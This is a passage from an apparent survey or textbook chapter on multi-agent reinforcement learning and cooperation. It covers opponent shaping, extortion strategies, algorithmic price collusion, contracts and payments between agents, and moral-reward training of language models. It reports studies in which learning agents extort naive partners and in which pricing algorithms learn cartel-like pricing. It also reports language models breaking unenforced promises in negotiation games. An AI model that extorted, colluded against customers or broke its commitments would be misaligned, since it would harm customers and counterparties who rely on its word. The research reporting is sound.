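LOLA earns more than naive learning against either partner, so a self-interested designer choosing between the two would pick LOLA. In Coins, a game with coins of two colours, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents collected were their own colour, while naive learners collected coins regardless of colour.

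The basic version of LOLA requires access to the partner's policy parameters. When the agents in Coins had to estimate the parameters from behaviour, the share of matching coins fell to about 60%. LOLA also assumes that the partner is a naive learner, which is false when both agents use it. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) describes a game in which this behaviour leaves both agents worse off.

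### Extortion with numbers

An agent that can influence its partner's learning may use that influence to take more than an equal share. Suppose a player who cooperates gives up 1 so that the other receives 2, and the agent cooperates with probability 0.8 after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A partner that always cooperates gives up 1 per round and receives 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 on average, a gain of 0.6. The agent receives 2 and gives up 0.8 on average, a gain of 1.2.

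| How often the partner cooperates | Agent's payoff per round | Partner's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Always | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The partner earns half as much as the agent whatever the partner does, and it earns the most by always cooperating. This is extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation the partner's best response while the extorter keeps the larger share of the gains. The physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described such strategies in 2012. A partner that learns the best response will always cooperate. With a probability only just above 0.5, the extorter could earn almost 1.5 per round and leave its partner with almost nothing.

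Extortion works badly against another extorter. If both agents follow the 0.8 rule, each is 80% as likely to cooperate as the other was one round earlier. Even if they start by cooperating, each has only an 11% chance of cooperating after ten rounds, and each collects about 5 points over a long game. If one agent raised its probability of returning cooperation to 0.9 while the other stayed at 0.8, it would collect 6.1. As long as its partner returns cooperation more than half the time, an agent gains by returning it more often. If both reach a probability of 1, they cooperate in every round and each earns 1 point per round.

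### Watching a partner learn

The learning-aware agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) observe how their partners learn, whereas LOLA uses a formula for the partner's learning. Naive agents see only the current game and update their policies between games. Learning-aware agents remember a whole series of games and maximise their total reward over the series, so they can learn by trial and error that returning cooperation in one game makes the partner more cooperative in the next.

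The hard part is giving each action the right credit. A naive agent learns from a batch of games played in parallel, so one action in one game hardly changes its policy. But that small change affects every game in the next batch. The method therefore credits an action with later rewards from the whole batch, and scales down the reward from the current game to match. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same networks with methods that gave the current game too much weight, the agents learned to defect against each other.

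Their analysis of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma had three main results:

- Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, even if they started by always defecting.
- Two agents that had learned to extort became cooperative when they trained against each other.
- Mixed groups of naive and learning-aware agents learned to cooperate, but groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection.

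The naive learners visibly change how they play during a series of games, which gives a learning-aware agent evidence that its behaviour affects theirs. Without them, an agent would have no experience linking its own defection to what its partners later learn.

Meulemans and colleagues also used this account to explain LOLA. A LOLA agent imagines a naive learner that starts from its real partner's policy. If the agent looks only a few steps ahead, the imagined learner still resembles the real partner, which is also trying to extort, and the pair learns to cooperate. If the agent looks many steps ahead, the imagined learner resembles an ordinary naive learner, and both agents keep trying to extort each other and earn low rewards. A new naive learner trained against one of these extorting policies learned to cooperate on unfair terms, as the explanation predicts.

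The method also worked in CleanUp-lite, a small two-player version of Cleanup. When paired with each other, learning-aware agents earned more, shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less than agents trained by the earlier methods in the comparison. They still took advantage of naive partners by leaving them more of the cleaning.

### Half the games against strangers

Weis and colleagues removed the division between naive and learning-aware agents. Each agent is a recurrent neural network that reads the whole history of the current 100-round game before choosing an action. It plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Agents are not told which kind of opponent they face.

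They tested two learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. One was A2C, a close relative of the A3C algorithm that trained the inequity-averse agents. The other was their own method, predictive policy improvement (PPI). A PPI agent trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward in a game, including its own next action. To choose an action $a$ after a history $x$, it uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimates the action's value, $\hat Q(x,a)$. It then picks actions with probability

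$$\pi(a\mid x)\propto p(a\mid x)\,e^{\beta\hat Q(x,a)},$$

where $p(a\mid x)$ is the network's prediction of what the agent would do and $\beta$ sets how strongly the estimated values shift that prediction. The agent plays 20,000 games this way and retrains the network on all the games so far, so the improved choices become its new predictions. It repeats this 30 times.

With both algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other but mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not reward cooperation. Most strategies that respond only to the agent's last move are of this kind. Cooperating benefits the agent only if it raises the opponent's chance of cooperating next by more than 50 percentage points, which is true of just one in eight of these strategies.

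### From adaptation to extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues explain the result as a chain of three steps, and they tested each step separately.

Training against varied opponents makes an agent adapt within a game. No single policy does well against every fixed strategy, so the agent has to work out which strategy it faces and respond to it. PPI agents trained only against random strategies learned to do this, and found the best response to several test strategies during a single game. Their network weights did not change during play, so the adaptation came entirely from how the network used the game's history, which is called in-context learning.

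Adaptation then makes the agent vulnerable to extortion. An agent that looks for the best response to any opponent will cooperate with an extorter, because cooperating is the best response to extortion. Weis and colleagues froze one of the adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one and took the larger share of the reward.

Finally, when Weis and colleagues trained two extorters against each other, each agent's pressure made the other more cooperative during the game. Training then reinforced this cooperation because it earned more reward, as in the example with the 0.8 rule.

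In the full experiment, the same agent therefore plays both roles from the earlier work. It adapts quickly within a game, like a naive learner, and its weights change slowly between games in response to how its partners adapt. Early in the mixed training, agents tried to extort each other in the opening rounds and cooperated more as the game went on. This is good evidence that the three steps also occur when the experimenters don't set them up.

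Two ablations, experiments that remove one part of the set-up, support the explanation:

- When agents knew the opponent's fixed strategy, or that it was another learner, they ended in mutual defection. They no longer had to work out whom they were facing, so they could defect against learners and still respond well to everyone else.
- When they trained only against another learner, they also ended in mutual defection. Nothing in their training had made them adaptive, so neither agent had anything to extort.

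In the second ablation, Weis and colleagues also changed the PPI agents' pre-training data from games between random strategies to random moves. The A2C agents, which had no such pre-training, also defected, so the missing opponents are still the most likely cause of the defection.

### How far the result reaches

The evidence for the chain is weaker with A2C. The new A2C agent earned even more against the frozen one than the PPI agent did (about 1.25 versus 0.9), but its strategy was irregular and looked more like exploiting a quirk than steady extortion. When two such agents trained together, they first moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later fell into mutual defection. A2C was reliable only in the mixed training.

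The fixed length of the games is another concern. A player can defect in the last round without retaliation, because no round follows. If both players expect that, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Weis and colleagues used 100 rounds to approximate an endless game, arguing that such small networks would behave much the same in both, but a more capable agent might learn to count the rounds and defect near the end.

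Varied opponents are also easy to generate in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. Five random numbers define an opponent, and many of the resulting strategies respond to the agent in some way. In Cleanup, a policy with random weights would mostly wander, so a designer would have to find or train useful opponents. Meulemans and colleagues had a version of this problem in CleanUp-lite, where naive agents learned too slowly from scratch and had to be handled separately.

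There were also only two players, and each saw exactly what the other had done. When five agents share a polluted river, an agent that withholds cooperation from a free rider also hurts everyone else.

### Building reciprocity in

Another approach is for the designer to supply the rule for retaliating, as Morri and colleagues did for their agent with a cooperative and a hostile policy. Their method, reciprocal Q-augmentation, trains the two policies on different versions of the agent's own value estimate:

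$$Q^C=Q(s,a_i,a_j)+\alpha^C Q(s,\hat a_j,a_i),$$
$$Q^D=Q(s,a_i,a_j)-\alpha^D Q(s,\hat a_j,a_i).$$

Here $a_i$ is the agent's action, $a_j$ is its partner's action, and $\hat a_j$ is the response the agent predicts from its partner. The last term in each line is the agent's role-swapped estimate of its partner's return. The cooperative version adds this term, and the hostile version subtracts it.

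To decide when to switch, the agent keeps a running total of the reward it has lost compared with playing against a cooperator. Better behaviour by the partner lowers the total, but never below zero. With a threshold of 5, for example, two defections in a row that each reduce the agent's reward by 3 would trigger retaliation, but a single one would not.

The switching rule led a selfish PPO learner to cooperate almost fully in the Stag Hunt, as it had in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation was harder to achieve in the Traveler's Dilemma, where each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, and whoever named it gets 2 more while the other loses 2. Each player wants to undercut the other slightly, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2, although both naming 10 would give them 20 in total. Two PPO learners earned 14 together. A PPO learner earned 19.3 together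 with a fully trained reciprocal agent, and 16.8 with one that was still learning, though the last figure is within the variation between runs.

Morri and colleagues limited the method to two players because an agent then knows who defected and can retaliate against that player. Their agents reciprocate more predictably than those of Weis and colleagues, but the reciprocity comes from the switching rule. The experiment with varied opponents is stronger evidence that self-interested agents can discover reciprocity themselves.

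### Who meets whom, and what they know

In larger groups, cooperation also depends on which agents meet. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, trained 32 deep Q-learners to play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Each agent saw only its current opponent's last action, which may have been against a different agent. The researchers generated 100 networks of each of three types.

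Agents defected more in dense networks. When Son and colleagues linked each pair of agents at random with a probability above 0.2, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. They suggest that an agent with many neighbours keeps meeting different strategies, so it rarely plays against retaliating opponents for long enough to learn that cooperation brings higher rewards.

Agents also defected more in networks where fewer links separated them. In one type of network, agents had four neighbours each on average, and Son and colleagues varied only how many links they rewired at random. Mutual defection made up less than 60% of interactions when the average distance was more than 3.5 links, but could exceed 90% when it was below 3. They conclude that defection spreads faster over short distances. But rewiring also breaks up clusters of agents who share neighbours, which might also protect cooperation,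 so the experiment does not isolate the effect of distance.

In another set of runs, agents could choose their partners from the whole population. Mutual cooperation was common when they saw only a candidate's past actions, but fell below 30% when they saw one past action plus the candidate's identity. Son and colleagues argue that this is because a defector only has to learn how to treat one chosen victim, while a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against each of its exploiters separately. With five or ten past actions visible, mutual cooperation recovered to above 50% even when agents also saw identities.

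Weis and colleagues also found that telling agents which opponent they were facing undermined cooperation. In both experiments, agents without identity labels had to respond to what an opponent did, so what they learned from one opponent carried over to the next. The effect of knowing an opponent's identity probably depends on what else agents know, since people often use identity to remember who has treated them well.

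### When cooperation is a cartel

Two sellers that keep their prices high are cooperating with each other at their customers' expense. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that Q-learners can learn to do this without being instructed to. Two simulated firms repeatedly chose among 15 prices, and each saw only the prices from the previous round. The learners were the same basic kind as those that ended in mutual defection in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, but they had more actions and far more rounds to learn in, typically hundreds of thousands.

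In the main experiments, profits rose 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the level of a monopoly. With a production cost of 1, the demand formula gives the following results for two firms charging the same price:

| | Price | Share of customers who buy | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.47 | 94% | 0.22 |
| A typical learned price | 1.78 | 83% | 0.32 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 73% | 0.34 |

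The firms' collective return rises by almost half, so by that measure the learners have solved their dilemma, but their customers pay 21% more and some stop buying. The effect is smaller with more competitors. Profits rise 85% of the way to the monopoly level with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one firm to undercut the other for one round. The other firm cut its price in response, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. Learners without memory, which could not retaliate, priced almost competitively. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the firms had learned to collude by punishing price cuts.

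Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the high prices in 1,024 pairs but disputed this conclusion. A forced price increase, which a colluding rival should welcome, was followed by the same price war as a price cut. In nine out of ten pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from any starting point, so the recovery after a cut is not evidence of a special response to cheating. Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They found that after a small cut, both firms dropped their prices further before recovering, and considered this hard to explain as a mere return to normal.

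Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable way to deviate from each learned strategy, instead of testing a single price cut. This deviation raised the deviating firm's profit by 17.5% on average. They argue that prices stay high because neither learner has discovered how to profit from cheating. Calvano and colleagues had found an average loss of only about 0.2% from imperfect play. However, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their agents for a fixed two million rounds with regular resets, and they checked only five pairs trained as in the original experiment, so the 17.5% may not apply to that experiment.

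Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, found that Q-learners responded to a one-round price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, and that the cheating firm lost money. This is consistent with the 17.5% figure, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also found that a single undercut usually fails, and a punishment can deter a simple deviation without deterring the most profitable one.

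This distinction affects which remedies for collusion might work. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from different training runs and stopped them from learning further, the gap between their prices and the competitive level shrank by 80%. Each agent had learned to coordinate with one particular partner. Regulators might therefore be able to disrupt collusion by changing which algorithms compete, but Calvano and colleagues found that re-paired agents partly recovered their profits when they could keep learning. Training against varied opponents could also weaken this remedy, since it teaches agents to adapt to unfamiliar partners.

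Tran and Yu's results with a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, show how much the training partner matters. They trained it to set prices by reinforcement learning, with its own profit as the reward:

- Against copies of itself, it learned a fixed markup close to the competitive level and ignored its rival's price.
- Against a program that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices near the monopoly level, but not to punish price cuts.
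- Against a program that kept undercutting it, it learned to match the cuts.

Copies of the agents trained against the two programs could earn the same high profits when playing each other. Only the agents that matched price cuts made cheating unprofitable, and only in four of nine runs. This difference would not be visible from prices or profits alone.

*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that even without retaliation, simple programs that estimate demand and then set the price that looks best can end up charging more than the competitive level. Slow learning is not a dependable safeguard against collusion, since in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), more advanced algorithms learned to collude much faster than Q-learners in some runs.

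Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret because firms rarely disclose how their software works. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in areas with two competing stations. Margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

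## Binding contracts and payments between agents

A self-interested agent reciprocates only if it has learned that defecting now will reduce its later rewards. A contract can penalize defection directly. In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) let selfish agents agree in advance on payments that depend on what each of them then does. This is a structural solution, like the penalties and bonuses in the public civility game, but the agents choose the payments themselves, and whatever one agent receives comes from another.

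### A payment for defecting

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2, suppose both players have signed a contract under which anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator $x$.

| Own action, partner's action | No contract | Contract | Contract with $x=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1 | $1+x$ | 2.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | $4-x$ | 2.5 |
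| Defect, defect | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Against a cooperator, an agent gets 3 for cooperating and $4-x$ for defecting. Against a defector, it gets $1+x$ for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Cooperating is better in both cases once $x$ exceeds 1. The threshold is the same in both cases because greed ($T-R$) and fear ($P-S$) both equal 1 in this game. In other games, $x$ has to exceed the larger of the two.

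When both players cooperate, nobody pays anything and each keeps the full 3. The contract works even in a single round, so the agents need neither patience nor memory. It also removes the incentive that led the independent Q-learners to defect while their partners were still acting at random. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), an earlier version of the same work, uses a payment of 1.5 in its Prisoner's Dilemma example. With that payment, cooperating with a random partner earns 2.75 on average, while defecting earns 2.25.

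### Adding a negotiation to the game

In general, a contract is a rule $\theta$ that fixes what every agent pays or receives for each state and each combination of actions. The payments always sum to zero. Haupt and colleagues put a negotiation in front of an ordinary Markov game:

1. One agent proposes a contract from a set of possible contracts.
2. The other agents accept or refuse it.
3. If they all accept, everyone plays the original game, and agent $i$'s reward for the joint action $a$ in state $s$ becomes $r_i(s,a)+\theta_i(s,a)$.
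4. If anyone refuses, everyone plays the original game without payments.

The theorem covers games in which every agent observes the full state. If the set of contracts is rich enough, the agents maximise their total reward in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent could gain by changing its strategy from any point onwards, including points that play never reaches. This rules out empty threats, such as a threat to refuse a contract the agent would be better off accepting.

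The Prisoner's Dilemma shows why the theorem holds. Suppose A proposes a contract and B accepts or rejects it. Without a contract they both defect and get 2 each, so B will accept any contract that leaves it with at least 2. A keeps the rest of the total, so it wants the largest possible total. The total is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 4 if neither does. A's best proposal therefore leads to mutual cooperation, even though A has no interest in B's welfare.

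However, A will not propose the even-handed contract in the table, because it does better with one that also makes B pay 1 to A whenever both cooperate, with penalties large enough to deter defection. A then gets 4 and B gets 2, the same as B would have had without a contract.

The guarantee depends on how the agents negotiate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had every player propose a contract and then vote on the proposals. They note that refusing the contract and defecting remains an equilibrium here. If all players have to accept and each expects another to refuse, no player can change the outcome by accepting alone.

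### Learning what a contract is worth

An agent can judge a contract only if it knows how the game will go under it. At the start of training, agents play badly under any contract, so a good one can look worthless and they may learn to refuse it before discovering its benefits. Haupt and colleagues address this with MOCA (Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning), in which agents first practise the game under many randomly chosen contracts and only then learn to propose and accept contracts.

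Haupt and colleagues tested this on single-move games and on simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource, with groups of two to eight agents. Agents with contracts generally achieved a higher total reward than agents trained separately or agents that could only send each other gifts.

The designer still has to decide which contracts are available. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) describes MOCA as restricting payments to agents whose behaviour fits certain patterns, so the designer must know roughly which behaviour matters. Haupt and colleagues also proved that a richer set of contracts leads to higher welfare, even when agents see only part of the state. But a larger set takes longer to explore, and agents may miss the best contract in it.

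Language models can read a contract without practising under it first, so Tewolde and colleagues could compare contracts with other ways of supporting cooperation. They told six models to maximise their own points in four dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which higher-earning models become more common.

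| Mechanism | Mixed population | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with full histories | 0.23 | not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The mediator is a program that players can let decide for them. It follows a published rule, so it can cooperate on a player's behalf only if the others have also let it decide for them.

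Contracts did best in the mixed population, though their lead over the mediator was small relative to the reported uncertainty. Selection nearly erased the differences between the last three mechanisms, so much of the gap in the mixed population came from models that used the mechanisms poorly. GPT-4o, the oldest model, was the weakest under contracts. Both GPT-4o and a small Qwen model even failed to solve a Stag Hunt with contracts available, although mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of that game without them. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models.

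### Gifts, promises and learned incentives

Agents can also pay each other without an agreement. With gifting, an agent can choose to send another agent some reward. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In zero-sum gifting, the giver loses what the recipient gains. In budget gifting, each agent has a fixed amount to give away per episode, and giving doesn't reduce its own reward.

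An unconditional gift doesn't change the recipient's incentives. If A gives B 1 point in every round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, B still scores 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. The gift has to depend on B's behaviour, or B has to learn that it does.

Gifts suit the Stag Hunt better because the obstacle there is risk. With payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 1, an agent that hunts while its partner forages gets 0, when it could have had 1 by foraging too. A gift of more than 1 for hunting would cover that loss, and once both agents hunt, neither has a reason to stop. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021), agents without gifts often learned to forage, while agents that could give gifts did so early in training and learned to hunt together. According to the paper, gifts can also create new equilibria in which an agent's behaviour depends on being paid.

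In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a binding promise from one player can make both better off without getting both to cooperate. Suppose A promises to pay B 1.1 if B cooperates. Cooperating is now better for B whatever A does. A still gains by defecting, so A gets 4 − 1.1 = 2.9 and B gets 1 + 1.1 = 2.1. Both do better than under mutual defection, but their total is 5 instead of the 6 they would get from mutual cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that payments which each player commits to unilaterally do not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Later designs therefore require the other players to accept a contract before it takes effect.

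Agents can also learn whom to reward and how much. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) gave each agent an incentive function that sets the rewards it sends to others. The agent adjusts this function by estimating how the rewards will change what the recipients learn, and how those changes will affect its own game reward. LOLA agents also try to steer their partners' learning, but only through their moves in the game. Yang and colleagues' agents outperformed such agents and often found a nearly optimal division of labour.

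This method, known as LIO, has the advantage over contracts that recipients can gain more than givers lose. This is possible because, according to *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, the incentive function determines the size of the reward, which isn't taken out of the giver's own. Creating rewards this way is harmless in a simulation, but a company paying another company's robots would need real money to cover them.

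### Incentives that keep up with changing rewards

A payment of 1.5 deters defection when an agent gains 1 by defecting. If every payoff becomes ten times as large, the agent gains 10 by defecting and the same payment is far too small. The dilemma hasn't changed, because greed and fear are both still present.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing rewards affect existing methods such as MATE, in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed size. By the paper's calculation, a token must be worth at least the larger of $P-S$ and $(T-R)/3$. This minimum is 1 with the payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 2, and rises to 10 when those payoffs are multiplied by ten.

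Their own method, DRIVE, calculates the payment from the agents' current rewards:

1. An agent that did at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward. A neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has sent.

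Suppose A keeps defecting and B keeps cooperating. A gets 4 and B averages 1, so the difference is −3. After the exchange, A has 1 and B has 4, so their payoffs have swapped. Against a cooperator, an agent now earns 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Against a defector, it earns 4 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Altmann and colleagues prove that the swap makes cooperation the best choice in any two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. The difference scales with the payoffs, so if all payoffs grow tenfold, it does too.

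The full swap happens only if A exploits B persistently, though. If the two have been cooperating for a long time, B's average is close to 3, so the penalty for a single defection is only about 1. That leaves A with roughly 3, the same as for cooperating. The penalty grows only as B's average falls.

Altmann and colleagues trained agents on the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, two versions of Coins and a 12-agent Harvest, with 20 runs of each. With stable rewards, DRIVE and MATE performed about equally well, with MATE slightly ahead in Harvest. The researchers then changed the scale of the rewards during training. In one test, rewards grew steadily to five times their original size, and in another they shrank to about 2% of it. Neither change had much effect on DRIVE. When rewards rose and fell in waves, cooperation dipped whenever they came close to zero but then recovered. MATE remained effective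 only in Harvest with steadily growing rewards, and in some tests it did worse than agents with no incentives at all. LIO remained effective under every change in the four-agent version of Coins but deteriorated in the other games.

These tests change everyone's rewards in the same way. If only one agent's apples became more valuable, DRIVE would transfer part of that agent's higher income to a neighbour, as if the agent had exploited others. DRIVE also relies on honest reports. In a two-agent exchange, an agent that understates its average by 2 takes 2 more points from its partner, so a selfish agent has a reason to lie. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false responses could undermine cooperation. A contract that depends on observed actions avoids this problem.

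### Voting for a ruler

Agents might also give an authority power over all of them, as the philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people must do to escape a war of all against all. In *Escaping the State of Nature*, Long (2019) tested this idea with four Q-learners on a 4 × 4 grid. On its turn, an agent earns 1 point for each square it owns. It gains 10 points by moving onto another agent's land, and the owner loses 25.

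After each round of turns, the agents vote on whether to defer to a "Sovereign". If more than half vote in favour, all four must stay where they are and farm until the next vote, and each receives a bonus. (Long gives the bonus as 10 points in one place and 15 in another.) If the vote fails, those who voted in favour lose 10 points. Long also let each agent learn from the others' turns, as if it had been in their position.

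Over 250,000 steps, invasions fell to zero and the agents learned to vote reliably for the Sovereign. Ordinary Q-learners could also vote, but they did so only sporadically and kept invading each other.

This shows that agents can learn to give up their freedom of action, but they had a lot of help. The ordinary learners' scores included the Sovereign's bonus, but they did not update their estimates from it, so the comparison cannot separate the appeal of peace from that of the bonus. There were also only three runs. The agents did not design the Sovereign or decide what it would punish. It stops invasions by making them impossible, and the only penalty it adds falls on agents that vote for it and lose. An agent that expects the vote to fail should therefore vote against the Sovereign, even if it would prefer peace.

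### Who enforces the contract?

In Haupt and colleagues' work, agents cannot break a contract because the payments are part of their rewards. The program that runs a simulation can easily enforce payments this way. Agents acting for different owners would need a court, a payment platform or some other institution that can collect the money.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, measured how contract enforcement affects language models. Two copies of a model cross a 4 × 4 board, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each square. One starts with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left.

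In the version without contracts, players could promise to pay for each other's moves, but nothing enforced these promises. On average, players failed to keep 32% of them, either deliberately or because they ran out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model. When players could first negotiate a contract enforced by a program, their combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. A player that could not hand over a promised chip scored 0.

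In another version, the contract stayed in ordinary language and a separate model judged which moves it covered. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal in 46% of games, compared with 61% without any contract and 79% with the program. The judge was highly accurate, so poor enforcement is unlikely to explain the lower rate. The contracts covered about as many squares in both versions, often slightly too few to reach the goal. But players with a contract in ordinary language made fewer additional deals, often on the grounds that their contract already covered what they needed.

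### Defection that is hard to detect

A contract can only penalise what somebody can observe. Suppose a monitor accuses a defector with probability $q$ and wrongly accuses a cooperator with probability $f$, and anyone accused pays $x$ to the other player. If both cooperate, the mistaken payments cancel out on average. Defecting raises an agent's expected payment by $(q-f)x$ and gains it 1 in the game, so cooperating is better when

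$$(q-f)x>1.$$

If the monitor catches half of all defections and wrongly accuses one cooperator in ten, $x$ must be above 2.5. A larger payment can make up for poor monitoring, but only up to what an agent can pay. If the monitor does no better than chance, no payment is large enough. This is consistent with the results of Haupt and colleagues. They prove that contracts reach the best possible total reward when agents observe everything, but for agents that observe less, they prove only that richer contracts help.

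### Who gets the gains

Under the theorem, the agent that proposes the contract can keep the entire benefit of cooperation. Choosing the proposer at random would give each player an average payoff of 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although each agreement would still favor the proposer. The guarantee requires a single proposer, so it does not cover letting every agent propose, which might seem fairer.

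The split also depends on what happens without a contract. If B would get only 1 on its own, it would accept 1, and A could keep 5. An agent with a beam could therefore profit from being a threat, because others would pay it to stop.

Language models divide the gains unevenly too. In experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, on the scale where 1 is the payoff from universal cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice".

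Wyse and colleagues studied boards where only one player could reach the goal alone. When the players negotiated over points, only one of them was promised any in 39% of cases. Stronger players that made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out 7.4 points ahead on average. When the players negotiated over which squares to pay for, the contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the stronger player needed to plan a new route and a contract together to benefit, and that the models settled for balanced agreements because they could not do this.

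### People who did not sign

"Socially optimal" in the theorem means the highest total reward for the agents in the game. Two sellers could sign a contract that fines whoever undercuts the other, and they would have a stable cartel without learning to punish price cuts. Making the customers parties to the contract would protect them by letting any of them refuse, but it would also let a single customer block an agreement that was good for everybody else.

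Contracts don't help with the moral dilemma on the street either. Two uncivil agents together earn slightly more than two civil ones, so a contract that maximised their total reward would not require civility.

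## Language models trained with moral rewards

A Q-learner starts with an empty table and learns about cooperation only from the rewards it receives. A language model has already learned from much text about fairness, promises and cheating, and its developers have usually trained it further to be helpful. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used the moral rewards they had designed for simple learners to train a language model on the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma.

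Developers commonly align language models by training them on people's preferences between pairs of answers, which leaves the values behind those preferences implicit. A moral reward is a formula that anyone can read and criticise, and it needs no human ratings. However, it is hard to show that a model trained this way has learned a moral principle rather than a habit of giving a particular answer.

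### Turning a language model into a player

The model was Gemma2-2b-it, which Google released in 2024. It has about two billion parameters, which was small even then. A round of the game works as follows:

1. A program writes a prompt that describes the payoffs, the two permitted answers and the players' previous moves.
2. The model answers. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and choose each token at random according to probabilities they calculate from the text so far. Here the answer "action1" means cooperate and "action2" means defect.
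3. The program converts the answer into a move and calculates the reward. Any other answer is illegal and earns −6.
4. After a batch of rounds, PPO adjusts the model so that answers that earned more than expected become more likely and the others less likely.

The neutral names prevent the model from relying on the everyday meaning of "cooperate". The penalty for illegal answers matters most under the deontological reward, which penalises defecting against a partner who has just cooperated and gives 0 for everything else. Without the extra penalty, a model that wrote nonsense would get the same reward as one that gave legal answers and never broke this norm.

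Tennant and colleagues compared the deontological reward with the game reward alone, a utilitarian reward equal to the sum of both players' game rewards, and the game and deontological rewards combined. The main opponent was a program playing Tit for Tat. They also trained two language models against each other and ran tests against programs that always cooperated, always defected or moved at random.

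### What the models learned

Models trained on the game reward learned to defect, while those trained on the utilitarian and deontological rewards learned to cooperate. Under the deontological reward, the model learned not to defect against cooperators and also to cooperate more generally, although the norm allows defection against a defector.

The Q-learners behaved similarly, but probably for a different reason. A Q-table has separate entries for each situation, so a deontological Q-learner's response to a defector can depend on how the program breaks ties. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training that makes "action1" more likely after the partner cooperates will probably also make it more likely after the partner defects, unless some reward counteracts this.

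The selfish model may have learned to defect against Tit for Tat, a poor long-run strategy, because its training rewarded each round separately. Developers usually apply PPO to language models by treating each prompt and answer as a complete episode. If the reward for an answer covers only the current round, the model gains by defecting whatever its partner does, and the partner's later retaliation doesn't reduce that reward. The selfish model would then be learning the single-round game, even when it played many rounds.

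By contrast, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, credited each answer with discounted rewards from later rounds as well. A model trained this way on its own game reward learned to cooperate with a fixed partner that reciprocated. This shows that a model trained on a selfish reward need not always defect, but it doesn't isolate the effect of counting later rewards, because the experiment also used a bargaining game and a different training algorithm.

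### Retraining a selfish model

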